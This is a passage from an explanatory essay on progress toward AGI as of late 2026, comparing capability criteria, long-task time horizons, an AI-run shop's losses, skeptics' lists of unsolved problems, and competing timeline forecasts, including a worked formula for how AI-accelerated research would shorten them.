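| Tasks that take people a long time | Longer tasks on METR's tests | Horizon of about a working week by November 2026 |
| Messy real environments | Better results in field tests | Mixed results from AI-run businesses |
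| Reliability | Fewer invented facts and errors over long tasks | Better, but still some failures on easy questions |
| Learning on the job | Models that update their own weights | Promising experiments, but most released models still rely on notes |
| Original insight | Confirmed hypotheses and papers in leading journals | Major new results in mathematics |

AI's capacity for original insight has changed the most. Most of the experts considered its absence a major shortcoming, and in spring 2026 Oriol Vinyals, a leader of Google's Gemini program, still said that models couldn't make real breakthroughs. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* also reports Vinyals saying that he would probably have called these models AGI if he had encountered them seven years earlier. Within months of his comments, AI had settled several famous problems in mathematics.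 These results don't show that AI is equally original in biology or history, where ideas take longer to check.

Progress on long tasks was also faster than expected. AISI had projected from earlier trends that models would handle month-long software tasks with 50% reliability by 2030. If the time horizon at that reliability is now one working week and keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach a month by about the middle of 2027, though half of the attempts at such tasks would still fail. 虎嗅网's article reports that Astra's time horizon in September was 12 hours at a 50% success rate but only 70 minutes at 80%.

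Running a business tests several of these abilities at once. The Claude model in the vending-machine experiment failed to make a profit. The same Chinese article describes a later AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave too readily and lost $62,000 in four months. A new shop run by a person might lose money too, so the late rent and the leave approvals are better evidence of poor judgment than the loss.

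AISI mostly interviewed people who think larger versions of current models could be enough for AGI, so its list may leave out problems that other experts consider fundamental. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* gives a skeptic's list of six problems: hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals), continual learning, learning from video, learning from little data, generalization, and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them.

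That claim is too strong. Fable's lead agent split one project among 28 teams, which is a form of hierarchical planning even though the plan later went wrong, and Astra learned new games from few moves. The lack of continual learning is more likely to be a fundamental gap. Both lists include it, Vinyals says learning from experience is still missing, and some of AISI's experts think AGI will be impossible without it. Others expect better use of notes and longer contexts to be enough. A fair test would give a model months of work at one company and measure whether it improves as much as a new employee does.

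### Why forecasts differ

According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, many experts expected general intelligence to take longer to arrive at the start of 2026 than they had a year earlier, then changed their minds as new results came in. Such large swings suggest that forecasters give recent news a lot of weight.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has one of the shortest timelines. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors said that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Previously, even the author with the shortest timeline had given only even odds of this happening before 2029. The authors now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

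*My AI Predictions for 2027* is much more cautious. It predicts that by the end of 2027 most people will accept that language models are reaching a plateau and will be discussing what kind of AI should replace them. It also predicts that AI will beat many unfamiliar video games by then, but will still fail to write clever prose or come up with great business ideas. The prediction about video games has already come true for small games. The one about business ideas looks doubtful after Mollick's trial, although a plan that impresses a professor may still fail to attract customers.

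The two forecasts differ mainly on whether AI will speed up the research needed to improve it. The AI Futures Project relies heavily on an estimate that this is already happening at one laboratory. If the speedup continues, better models will produce better research, which will produce better models. If language models plateau, that cycle will stop until someone finds a different method.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Imagine that eight years of research remain at today's speed. With no acceleration, the work takes eight years. If AI doubles the speed of research every year, it takes about 2.7 years, because

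work completed after T years = (2ᵀ − 1) / ln 2

With this kind of acceleration, 16 years of remaining research would still take only 3.6 years. Someone who expects it can therefore badly misjudge the number of unsolved problems and still be nearly right about the date. Without acceleration, the same mistake would make the predicted date eight years too early.

The evidence that AI is accelerating research is indirect. 80,000 Hours cites Anthropic's figure that Claude writes 80% of the company's code, and an October securities filing put the share for September above 90%. But writing code is only part of research. If people still have to choose the experiments, wait for computing time and judge the results, those steps will limit how fast research can go. An AI that can't tell when a research paper has grown too long may also be a poor judge of which experiments are worth running.

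Hassabis's forecast falls between these two. In spring 2026 he said that AGI was possible within five years, and that its effect would likely be ten times as large as the Industrial Revolution's and come ten times as fast. Forecasts about particular tasks are easier to check. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher asked AI to rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model. The site worked, but it had many factual errors and missing parts. The researcher gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on the first try by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by late 2027.
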